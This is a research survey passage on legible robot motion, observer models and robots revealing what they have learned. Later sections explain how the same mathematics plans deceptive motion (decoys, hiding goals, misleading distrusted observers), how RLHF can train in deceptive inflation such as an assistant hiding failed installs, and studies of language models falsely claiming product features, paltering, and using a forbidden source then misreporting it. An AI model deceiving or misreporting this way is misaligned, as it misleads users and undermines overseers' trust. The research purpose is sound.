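Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea with a simulated point that moved toward one of two goals. They expected people to find the motion clearer as the limit rose to some intermediate value, then less clear beyond it. They tried seven settings: one that allowed only the predictable path, and limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 in the units of their cost function. Of the 320 people they recruited online, 297 gave usable answers. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they recognized the goal. The researchers scored speed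 and correctness together, as in the experiment with three characters.

The limit explained about 20 percent of the variation in scores. Every limit from 20 upward produced significantly more legible motion than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at 40. Despite the predicted decline, scores beyond 40 were not significantly lower, and the data were just enough to rule out a drop of 2.8 points or more between 40 and 320.

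The times at which people stopped the video suggested why. With the largest limits, most people stopped it near the beginning and the others waited until near the end. Anyone who guessed during the first swing to the right did not have to make sense of the motion that followed, so the score contained hardly any information about the middle of the motion.

In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore chose the stopping point themselves. They showed people the first half of the motion for the predictable path, the limit of 40 or the limit of 320, then asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence in a wrong guess counted as negative. People were more confident with the limit of 40 than with the other two, and guessed right more often. The reported p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is apparently a misprint, since the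 test statistic (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02. People who saw the motion with the limit of 320 also believed much more strongly that the point was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

The claim in Dragan and Srinivasa's abstract that confidence falls outside the trust region thus depends on the follow-up. The follow-up is decent evidence that extreme exaggeration confuses people, but it doesn't show where between 40 and 320 the confusion starts. The limit of 40 also doesn't transfer to other settings, because it depends on the scale of the scene and the cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the direct path is. They also expect a human arm to need a tighter limit than a robot arm, because people quickly notice odd human movement.

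A trust region keeps the robot away from motions for which the model of the observer is wrong, but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it does not fix the model. The model can be wrong in several ways, and a trust region helps with some of them more than others.

### A missing hypothesis

The modeled observer assumes that the robot is pursuing one of the listed goals, so a very bad path to B counts as good evidence for B if it is an even worse path to A. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) attributes the extreme detours of legible planners to this assumption. The paper's remedy, also used in the office example, is to add the hypothesis that the robot is doing something else, under which every path is equally likely.

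As an illustration with invented numbers, the observer in the two-goal example could give "something else" a prior of 0.02 and A and B priors of 0.49 each. On a scale where a direct reach for a goal has a likelihood of 1, every path has a likelihood of 0.05 under "something else". The cost of the path so far now matters because it lowers the likelihood of both goals but not of "something else".

| Halfway point | Length compared with direct path | Belief in B, two goals only | Belief in B, with "something else" | Belief in "something else" |
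|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | under 0.01 |
| (1.5, 2) | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | under 0.01 |
| (3, 2) | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| (5, 2) | 2.4 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| (10, 2) | 4.7 | 0.88 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

The extra hypothesis changes almost nothing for moderate paths. But the belief in B now peaks near (3, 2), so a planner would stop exaggerating there even without a separate limit. The designer still has to choose the prior and likelihood for "something else", and those numbers determine where the exaggeration stops, much as $C_{\max}$ does.

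Unlike a plain cost limit, which considers only the path's own cost, this approach can account for how the other available paths affect how surprising a path is. In a small test from their 2020 work, Sreedharan and colleagues showed people two almost identical maps. The robot's path was equally far from the expected straight line in both, but one map offered more paths closer to that line. The 22 people whose answers the researchers kept rated the robot's path slightly more surprising on that map, averaging 8.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, against 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04).

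The remedy leaves "something else" undefined, but people's reactions would depend on what they come to believe instead. Someone who thinks the arm has malfunctioned may reach for the off switch, while someone who thinks it is signaling may try to work out the message.

People readily see odd movement as signaling. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving point that represented someone walking, seen from above. The further the path departed from the shortest one, the more strongly people judged that the walker was trying to communicate (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). When barriers in the scene explained the same movements, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7. The question itself suggested communication, which probably raised the ratings. But other participants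 had little trouble thinking of ordinary reasons for the strange paths, so people were not choosing communication merely because nothing else came to mind. Observers can also conclude that the movement is its own purpose. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* notes that adults can do this when they see an action that doesn't efficiently achieve any external goal.

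The placeholder becomes less adequate over repeated encounters. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to be less surprised by the second strange detour than by the first, partly because they have formed a new explanation by then. To stay legible, a robot would have to find out what that explanation is.

### A wrong cost function

None of the five people who described how HERB would reach for a bottle expected a smooth, direct motion. A trust region gives little protection against this kind of error, because the robot measures the limit with the same mistaken cost function. If people expect HERB to keep its big hand away from the other bottle and the cost function ignores clearance, a path that brushes past the bottle can be well within the limit and still alarm them.

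Some planners assume that the observer knows everything the robot knows about its task. Persiani and Hellström point out that two earlier methods for acting under uncertainty use the same decision model for the robot and the observer. An observer modeled this way would understand a detour that the robot makes because of a stiff joint, but a visitor who doesn't know about the joint would not.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose two remedies. The robot could learn the cost function from demonstrations by the person who will be watching, although inverse reinforcement learning is hard for arms with many joints. Alternatively, the person could learn the robot's cost function by getting used to its motion. In their preliminary results, familiarity helped with motions that minimized squared speed, but it helped much less with motions that were less natural.

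A robot can also learn the observer model from people's guesses, as Wallkötter and colleagues proposed with SLOT-V. But a neural network needs thousands of examples, is harder to inspect than a formula, and lacks the safety guarantees a designer might be able to derive from a formula. Where safety matters, Wallkötter and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters. Similar considerations may explain why designers still write cost functions by hand. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses a handwritten cost function instead of a learned reward function because it gives the designer more control over what the planner optimizes.

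Learning the observer model does not remove the Goodhart problem either. SLOT-V's training paths ran through a few random points above a table. A planner that optimizes the network's score could easily find a path unlike any of them, where the network's output is unreliable. A learned observer model therefore still needs something like a trust region, but one that keeps the robot close to the training data.

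The cost function also affects how researchers judge their results. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) measures legibility with Dragan and Srinivasa's score, using path length as the cost. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes people's real beliefs as impractical to obtain and replaces them with a formula that uses only positions, not speed. These shortcuts are reasonable because researchers can't run a user study for every version of a program. But if the planner and the evaluation share an observer model, a mistake in the model inflates both the motion's score and the published result.

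### Observers who differ

Even a correct model of one person can be wrong about the next. A robot could allow for this by keeping several observer models, each with a probability, and choosing the motion that does best on average:

$$\max_\xi \sum_o P(o)\ \text{Legibility}_o[\xi]$$

Suppose the robot is reaching for goal B and considers it equally likely that the person has or hasn't noticed a third possible goal, C at (3, 4). When the hand is halfway along the direct path, the belief in B is 0.61 for a person who considers only A and B, and 0.41 for one who also considers C. If the hand swings out to (1.5, 2) instead, the first person's belief rises to 0.76 and the second's falls to 0.35.

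At the halfway point, the swing does better on average, with 0.56 against 0.51 for the straight reach. But a person who has noticed C will think after seeing the swing that C is the most likely goal. A robot that tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off observer would reach straight for B, because the worst case is then 0.41 instead of 0.35. Maximizing the average may be right if a wrong guess only causes a short delay, but the worst case matters more if a wrong guess makes two hands collide over the same object.

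The robot can narrow down which of its models fits the person by watching how they react, for instance whether they move toward B or C. It can still misjudge people who fit none of its models, which is the same missing hypothesis problem that arises with goals.

### Too much faith in exact inference

An observer model can have the right goals and costs and still overestimate how well people reason. In the driving study, the exact learner needed only one example. The robot chose that example because the modeled learner could notice tiny differences between paths, an ability people don't have.

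Approximate models remove this incentive, though most of the ones Huang and colleagues tried hardly helped. Before testing people, the researchers simulated each kind of learner and gave it the examples chosen for every other kind. The examples chosen with the Euclidean distance between paths worked well for a broad range of simulated learners, and the same distance later produced the best results with people. This is only one case, but testing a robot's examples on learners it was not designed for takes little effort and could show that the robot relies too heavily on one theory of learning.

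The approximate models still have the learner consider every candidate and weigh it by a fixed rule, but people seem to come up with a few candidates as they watch. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models an observer who proposes goals that commonly go with the steps seen so far, then discards those that would make the actor's behavior irrational. The model predicted people's guesses better than exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of goals, and used a fraction of the computation. It also reproduced garden-path errors, in which a misleading early cue leads people to guess the wrong goal.

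Legible motion puts most of its exaggeration at the start, which could be a problem if people don't consider every possible goal from the beginning. If the arm's first swing suggests a goal that isn't on the robot's list, the person may not think of the real one until later. A robot that assumes exact inference has no reason to guard against this, because an exact observer would have considered the real goal all along.

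### Testing with people

All these errors concern what people infer, so researchers can check for them by asking people, but the motions they show determine which errors they can find. Wallkotter and colleagues compared ten legibility formulas on a fixed set of handmade motions. A planner might never choose any of those motions, and nobody designed them to exploit a particular formula's mistakes. A formula could therefore do well on the whole set and still favor the path through (10, 2). To detect this, researchers have to show people the motions the planner produces when it optimizes the formula, including the most extreme ones it is allowed to make.

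The question researchers ask people is also a proxy for legibility. In Dragan and Srinivasa's main experiment, people watched motions with a limit of 320, and the score showed no significant harm. The confusion appeared only when the researchers stopped the video halfway and let people answer that the point was heading for neither goal.

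## The same mathematics can mislead

A robot with a poor model of its observer can mislead people by accident, and a good model also lets it mislead them on purpose. Behavior is deceptive if the robot chooses it to make the observer believe something false. The formula for legible motion produces such behavior when a false goal replaces the true one.

Suppose the hand in the two-goal example is again reaching for B at (1, 4), but passes through (−1.5, 2) on the way. At that point the hand is 2.06 from A and 3.20 from B, so the modeled observer's belief in A is 0.76. The legible path through (1.5, 2) produced the same belief in B. The misleading path is longer than the legible one because the hand still has to cross over to B. It is 38 percent longer than the direct path, compared with 11 percent for the legible path.

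### Planning a false impression

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa began studying such motion in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and added further experiments in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). Their robot either keeps the observer's belief in the true goal $G^*$ as low as possible throughout the motion, or keeps the belief in a decoy as high as possible:

$$\min_\xi \int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \int P(G_{\text{decoy}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt$$

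With two goals, the beliefs add up to 1, so the two aims are the same, and Dragan describes the result as the opposite of legibility. With more goals, the robot also has to pick a decoy, and some decoys allow more convincing motions than others. A robot can also use the formula honestly, to check whether a motion it planned for other reasons would deceive someone.

People who want to deceive move in much the same way. Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a simulated point in 11 scenes. In 67 percent of cases, they exaggerated the motion toward the wrong goal. In 14 percent, they alternated between suggesting one goal and the other, and in about 5 percent they kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible.

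The researchers then showed 313 people part of a motion planned with one of these strategies and asked them to guess the goal. Exaggeration fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Ambiguity worked better than the model had predicted. Many people who saw the point move straight up the middle were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other.

Deceptive motion also worked with the arm of the robot HERB in a test with 120 people. The people it fooled had reasoned in line with the observer model. One wrote that the first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other bottle. When the arm turned toward the real goal, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of the arm's angle.

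In a game with the real robot, 12 people tried to guess which of two bottles HERB would take and grab it first. HERB moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterward, people rated it as a better adversary and as less trustworthy. Only seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three thought HERB had to move that way, for example because "it had to stretch its arm out". These proportions are rough because the sample was small, but they suggest that people can miss a robot's deception because they are used to excusing clumsy movements.

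### Showing the false and hiding the true

The exaggerated and the ambiguous paths deceive in different ways. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) borrows a distinction from the theory of military deception between simulation, which shows the false, and dissimulation, which hides the true. In its example, a convoy takes an important passenger to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches. If the convoy simulates a false destination, the controller sends the assassin to the wrong place. If it only hides the true one, the controller doesn't know where to send the assassin but might guess right.

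Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. They measure simulation by how far the most probable false goal leads the real one. At (−1.5, 2), A has probability 0.76 and B has 0.24, so simulation is 0.52. At (0, 2), the two goals are tied, so simulation is zero, but the hand's position still hides the true goal.

The layout of the scene limits how long a path can stay deceptive. In the two-goal example, the hand reveals B as soon as it is closer to B than to A. It can move up the center line to (0, 4) without revealing B, but any point less than 1 unit from B is closer to B than to A. Going to (0, 4) and then to B is 21 percent longer than the direct path, so hiding the true goal adds less distance here than suggesting the false one.

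An observer who sees the whole path learns the real goal, because the path stops there. This matters if the robot has to deceive the same person again, because someone who notices that it always suggests the wrong one of two goals can pick the other. In a last experiment, Dragan and colleagues had 51 people watch six motions, guess the goal halfway through each, and then see where the point really went. The exaggerated motion fooled everyone the first time, while the ambiguous motion fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth time, the ambiguous motion fooled significantly more people than the exaggerated one.

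A strategy that mixed deceptive and legible motion worked best overall. The researchers modeled the situation as a game in which the person decides whether to trust the robot, and calculated that the robot should deceive at random half the time and move legibly otherwise. In the experiment, the point deceived people in four of the six rounds and moved legibly in two. People still believed it in the sixth round, apparently because it had sometimes been honest.

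Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested deceptive planners against a neural network that was trained on the full path and true destination after every trip. Existing planners, designed for a single encounter, soon stopped deceiving it. A planner that accounted for how the network would learn kept deceiving it in simulated grids. The experiments did not involve people, who may learn faster or give up sooner.

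### Clear to one observer, misleading to another

A robot may have both friends and opponents watching it. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (February 2026) represents each observer by the region they can see and a number for their motive, from 1 for fully trusted to −1 for fully distrusted. It looks for a path that is legible to trusted observers and illegible to the others. A path's illegibility is 1 minus its legibility, so delaying a correct guess about the robot's goal and causing a wrong one both count as illegibility.

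In one scene, a trusted and a distrusted observer could see partly overlapping areas in front of the goals. A straight path had a legibility score of 0.438 for both observers. A path that used a decoy scored 0.539 for the trusted observer and 0.294 for the distrusted one. The planner did better still with a path outside the distrusted observer's view, which scored 0.540 and 0. The zero is a convention, though, and an observer who sees nothing would still guess correctly a third of the time with three equally likely goals.

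The advantage disappears when the distrusted observer can see everything the trusted one sees. In such a scene, with motives of −0.25 and 1, the planner's path had a legibility of 0.390 for the trusted observer, lower than the 0.431 for the straight path, which ignores both observers. Two people who see the same motion and reason the same way reach the same conclusion, so the robot can inform one and mislead the other only if they see or know different things. These results all come from modeled observers.

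### A false impression from true examples

Cao and colleagues' definition of deceptive planning covers objectives as well as goals. The observer weighs candidate reward functions by the usual exponential rule. In their experiments, the observer predicts only destinations, but the definition also covers a robot meant to make people believe in the wrong reward weights. Unlike the reaching arm, such a robot can mislead people with entirely genuine behavior.

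Suppose a person thinks that avoiding a mud crossing could be worth anything from 0 to 10 steps to the delivery robot, with every value equally likely. Their average estimate of this value, $m$, is 5, and the true value is 3. The robot can show the person that it takes a two-step detour, that it refuses a four-step detour, or both.

| What the robot shows | Values of $m$ still possible | Average estimate |
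|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| Only the two-step detour | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| Only the refusal of four steps | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| Both | 2 to 4 | 3 |

If the person sees only the two-step detour, their estimate is twice the true value, although the robot behaved as it always does. The person's predictions also get worse. Before the demonstration, they would have given a 60 percent chance that the robot would take a four-step detour around one patch of mud. Afterward they give it 75 percent, but the robot would not take that detour.

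The demonstration counts as a small improvement by the usual measure, even though it moves the person's average estimate away from the truth. Ruling out the values below 2 makes all the remaining ones more probable, including the true one, so the probability the person assigns to $m$ being between 2.5 and 3.5 rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

A robot that behaves genuinely can still mislead an observer who reasons this way only so far, because its behavior never rules out the true value. Even a long series of well-chosen detours would leave the average at 6.5 or less. To push it higher, the robot would have to act against its own objective, for instance by taking a ten-step detour around a single patch. A person who knows that the robot chose the example may also take the lack of a longer detour as a clue.

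People may be easier to mislead than this calculation suggests. The researchers in the driving study were trying to inform people, yet those who had seen a car use only one of the two strategies predicted the other worse than people who had seen neither. The hand's arrival at B reveals its goal, but a person with a false idea of the robot's objective may keep it until the robot happens to face a situation that contradicts it.

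### Misleading without a misleading target

A system can also mislead people because of how its developers trained it, even if nobody gave it a false belief to aim for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behavior, a program learns a reward function that predicts their preferences, and further training steers the system toward behavior that scores well. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if those people see only part of what the system does.

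Their analysis compares two quantities. $J(\pi)$ is the average true value of what a policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is its average value as it appears to the evaluator. The evaluator may overestimate some outcomes, by an average amount $\bar E^+$, and underestimate others, by an average amount $\bar E^-$. It follows that

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

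Lang and colleagues define two ways for training to go wrong, both relative to a reference policy, which in their theorem is the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy more than the reference policy, and the policy looks better than the reference policy.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the reference policy, but the policy is truly worse.

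One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, install it while hiding any error messages, or skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and a success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to fix, and skipping the package 0. When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 percent chance that the assistant skipped the package, so the user gives an empty log an expected value of −1.

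| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the package | 0 | −1 |

Training on the user's approval therefore favors hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Suspicion would help only if the user considered a hidden failure at least 80 percent likely whenever the log showed nothing.

Overjustification is less familiar because it makes people better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on the past week and leave time to plan the next one. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the advisor learns more about the past week, but the meeting is less useful. Similarly, an assistant can produce a long log that the user would rather not read, so that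 the user doesn't suspect it did nothing.

The theorem requires that the same state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. It also requires that the truly best policy not be among the best-looking ones, nor the best-looking policy among the truly best. The best-looking policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues also assume that the evaluator provides unlimited comparisons, applying the familiar exponential rule to what they believe happened, and that the training method treats the evaluator as having seen everything.

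The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. By the equation, the evaluator must either overestimate it more (a higher $\bar E^+$) or underestimate it less (a lower $\bar E^-$). The first case is deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better. The second is overjustification, because the policy is also worse.

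The argument doesn't require the system to model its observer or intend to deceive, because training selects the behavior for the impression it makes. The theorem doesn't show how large the effect will be, and it doesn't apply if the behavior that looks best is also the best. The gap would disappear if the evaluator knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly about what it implied, because the evaluator would then not be misled by a silent log.

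A training method can also account for what the evaluator could not see. In four small tests, standard training never found the best policy, and a corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the user's choices did not contain enough information to show what they wanted. The correction also requires knowing what people believe when they see each log, which is the same difficult modeling problem that arises in designing legible robots.

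### Experiments with language models

Experiments on language models have since shown effects of this kind. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The shopper wanted a certain feature but had no information about whether the cheapest product had it. When the assistant knew that the feature was missing, the small model Llama-3-8b falsely claimed it was there in 11.8 percent of cases before the training and 67.9 percent afterward. When the assistant didn't know whether the product had the feature, it claimed that it did in 20.9 percent of cases before the training and 84.5 percent afterward.

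The model's claims had drifted away from its beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, so it does not seem to have become confused about the products. More than 80 percent of its responses now received the top satisfaction rating.

The training also increased paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out the high risk, so a shopper who checked every sentence would find nothing false. This is the verbal equivalent of showing only the two-step detour. Each instance of paltering also did more damage after training. The associated loss in the quality of people's purchases grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the loss from unsupported claims hardly changed. A language model did the labeling, and human labelers often disagreed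 about the same texts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar result for small models that search for information. At first, the models almost never looked up answers in a source they could access but were forbidden to use. After training that rewarded only correct answers, they did so nearly every time. Breaking this rule was not in itself deceptive, but in a small share of cases the models also presented what they had found as the result of an ordinary search. The same kind of training did not consistently increase deception in a role-playing task, so the effect depends on whether deception helps the model earn reward.

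The same training method can reduce deception if the reward measures it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models over whole conversations to be less deceptive. Li and colleagues point out that this approach requires knowing the facts or measuring what the listener believes, which is rarely possible in open-ended work.

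### Communication or manipulation

Legible robots, deceptive robots and teachers all choose their behavior for its effect on someone's beliefs, so that alone does not make influence manipulative. The most obvious test is whether the resulting belief is true. By this test, the swing to the right on the way to B is communication and the swing to the left is deception.

The test is harder to apply when people hold several beliefs at once. After the two-step detour, the person correctly believes that $m$ is at least 2, but their estimate of 6 is wrong. Whoever chose the demonstration could defend it by pointing to the true belief while benefiting from the false one. Knowing that a belief is true also doesn't tell us how it was produced. A cautious car that exaggerates its braking may lead a passenger to believe correctly that it is cautious but to misjudge its weights.

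Requiring representative evidence, meaning examples that reflect how the robot usually behaves, would rule out good teaching if taken literally, because a typical sample would mostly show the car on an empty road. It would also rule out legible motion, because the robot would not swing out if nobody were watching.

A better test is whether the person would keep the same conclusion after seeing the evidence the robot left out. The person would lower the estimate of 6 to 3 after seeing the robot refuse the four-step detour, but would still believe in B because the rest of the motion confirms it. A robot can run this test by adding the omitted examples to its observer model and measuring how much the modeled belief changes. The result depends on the model's accuracy, and the robot also needs a way to decide which omitted examples matter.

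Some deception seems harmless even though it fails both tests. Dragan and colleagues mention feints in sport and therapy robots that trick patients into exerting more force. These examples suggest asking whether the person would endorse the method if they understood it. Someone who plays against HERB can expect feints. One participant in the bottle game trusted the robot as much as before because it had not broken any rules. A patient might agree in advance to let the robot sometimes display less force than they are using, though telling them each time would spoil the effect.

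Endorsement is a poor test of whether behavior is deceptive, since the patient who agrees to the trick still believes something false. It is a better test of whether the deception is acceptable, but only if the person knows what they are endorsing. The shoppers' high ratings do not count because they could not see the faults in the answers they rated. Agreement in one setting also may not carry over to another. Other players in the bottle game accepted that HERB had played by the rules, but trusted it less after learning it could trick them.

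| Behavior | Is the belief true? | Does it survive the omitted evidence? | Would an informed person endorse the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging right on the way to B | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Swinging left on the way to B | No | No | In a game |
| Showing only the two-step detour to seem more averse to mud | In part | No | Probably not |
| Understating a patient's force | No | No | Perhaps, if asked beforehand |
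| Hiding a failed installation | No | No | No |

The planner for friends and opponents shows why endorsement has to come from the observer. The robot's operator chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each observer, and the planner treats that observer as trusted or distrusted accordingly. An observer given a negative number has not agreed to this and, if the plan works, will not find out in time to object.

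## Robots that show people what they have learned

A robot that learns its objective from people does not benefit when they have false beliefs about what it has learned. If it has learned the wrong weights, people must notice the mistake before they can correct it, and they can notice only what the robot lets them see. In this setting, the person knows the true reward function and the robot has an estimate of it. These roles are reversed when a robot teaches a person a reward function it already knows.

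Suppose the delivery robot's owner thinks that avoiding one mud crossing is worth three extra steps. From a few demonstrations, the robot knows only that this value, $m$, lies between 2 and 8. If every value in that range is equally likely, its average estimate is 5. An owner who can't see this might next demonstrate that a ten-step detour is too long, which the robot already knew. If the robot instead shows that it would take a four-step detour around one patch of mud, the owner can tell it to walk straight through. That rules out every value above 4 and lowers the robot's average estimate to 3.

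*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes a loop in which a machine explains its estimate of a reward and a person corrects it, for cases where both pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Sanneman's thesis calls this two-way exchange transparent value alignment, and argues that direct feedback about what a robot has learned can help people teach it. The trade-off the thesis found between complete explanations and workload concerns the first half of the loop, in which the person comes to understand the estimate. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* adds the second half. Its program explains the reward function it has learned from ranked examples, and a tester decides whether the explanation passes. If it fails, the program offers alternatives and uses the tester's reactions to improve the reward function.

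A person can understand what a robot has learned without teaching it successfully, and the reverse is also possible. They may see exactly what is wrong and still give a correction that the robot misinterprets. They may also improve the robot's estimate by answering its questions without knowing what it has learned.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

Robots often learn preferences by showing a person two motions and asking which is better. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It has already learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the person concludes that it still hasn't learned to stack.

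To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what its questions suggest. Habibian and colleagues summarize the robot's knowledge as $z$, which lists the average and the standard deviation of each feature across the motions it might currently choose. Their modeled person expects the options in a question $Q$ to resemble those motions:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\|(\mu_Q,\,\sigma_Q)\, -\, z\|^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and standard deviation of the features in the question. Suppose the robot always stacks the dishes correctly, at a distance of 0 from the stack, and its carrying height averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and correct stacking in both options matches these values exactly. If one option instead leaves the dishes at a distance of 1, the question is only 61 percent as likely, so it is weaker evidence of what the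 robot has learned.

The robot then picks the question that maximizes

$$I(\theta^*; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

The first term is the information the robot expects to gain about the person's true weights $\theta^*$ from the answer $q$. The second is the modeled person's belief in the robot's actual state of knowledge $z^*$, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. If the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent, each answer eventually adds less information, so the robot's questions shift from gathering information to showing what it has learned.

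In simulation, a robot that chose questions only to help itself learn revealed no more of its knowledge to the person than one that asked random questions, and a robot that chose questions only to reveal its knowledge learned no faster than one that asked random questions. Choosing questions for both purposes did about as well on each measure as the method designed for that measure alone.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks. For each task, they answered eight questions from a robot that asked purely informative questions and eight from one that used the combination. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing of what the robot was learning, but their ratings of the robots' final learned behavior did not differ significantly (p = 0.233).

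A second study, with ten new participants, found that that view can still have practical value. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, people recognized that it had learned the other two preferences but not this one. After 12 informative questions, they were unsure about all three. In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but when the questions were informative, they answered all 12 and never felt confident enough to stop.

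In these studies, people could choose either motion or say "I don't know". Those answers are enough when the robot is only uncertain. But if it were confident and wrong, a question that revealed what it had learned might show two motions that both put the dishes in the wrong place. The person would see the error, but none of the available answers would correct it.

### Naming the uncertain feature

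A robot can also ask for a new demonstration and say what it should focus on, instead of offering the person two options. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu begin with a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance doesn't matter to the person or whether they were too busy with the cup to control the distance.

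The researchers express this with a separate attention factor $\beta_i$ for each feature $\phi_i$ of a demonstration $\tau$:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

The probability depends only on the product of attention and importance, so an importance of 2 with an attention of 0.1 predicts the same behavior as an importance of 0.2 with full attention. More demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish between these two cases.

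The robot identifies the doubtful features by how much they vary. People who are controlling a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range, but what counts as narrow depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of features a person might attend to, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator was and wasn't controlling it. Given real demonstrations, the robot considers all possible sets of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the observed variation. Before this step, a language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple, since these would vary too.

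The robot then names the feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives them different attention factors. In the old ones, it treats the distance to the laptop as weak evidence and the other features as strong evidence. In the new ones, it treats the distance to the laptop as strong evidence and the other features as weak evidence. If the person tilts the cup while concentrating on the laptop, the robot therefore does not conclude that tilting is fine.

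In simulation, up to five targeted demonstrations usually recovered more of the true reward than the same number of demonstrations about randomly chosen features. The benefit was smaller for some features, such as height above the table, which demonstrators often got right by accident when they attended only to the other three features. But the simulated people always concentrated on exactly what the robot requested, and real people might not.

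Twelve people therefore taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. The researchers told them to keep it upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The robot's starting knowledge came from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the distance to a person or the distance to the laptop. Each participant gave three new demonstrations for each problem under three conditions:

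- **Unguided:** The robot simply asked them to show it the task.
- **Rollout:** The robot first carried the mug the way it currently thought best.
- **Explanation:** The robot said which feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers then used the true reward function to compute how much the new demonstrations improved the motions chosen with the learned one. On their scale, an improvement of 1 equals the difference between the worst and best motions in a test set.

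| Request | Change in true reward | Workload rating | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and it did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001). But the gain was only about 2 percent of the range, and the conditions also differed in whether the robot used the special attention factors. It used them only after an explanation, because only then had it told people what to attend to. Without those factors, the explanation condition scored −0.017, practically the same as the others. When the researchers applied the factors in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

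The better reward thus came mainly from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation gave it a reason to assume that people had focused on the feature it had trouble with. After a rollout, people often misidentified that feature, so the same assumption would often have been wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so it could also have missed a real difference between the demonstrations themselves.

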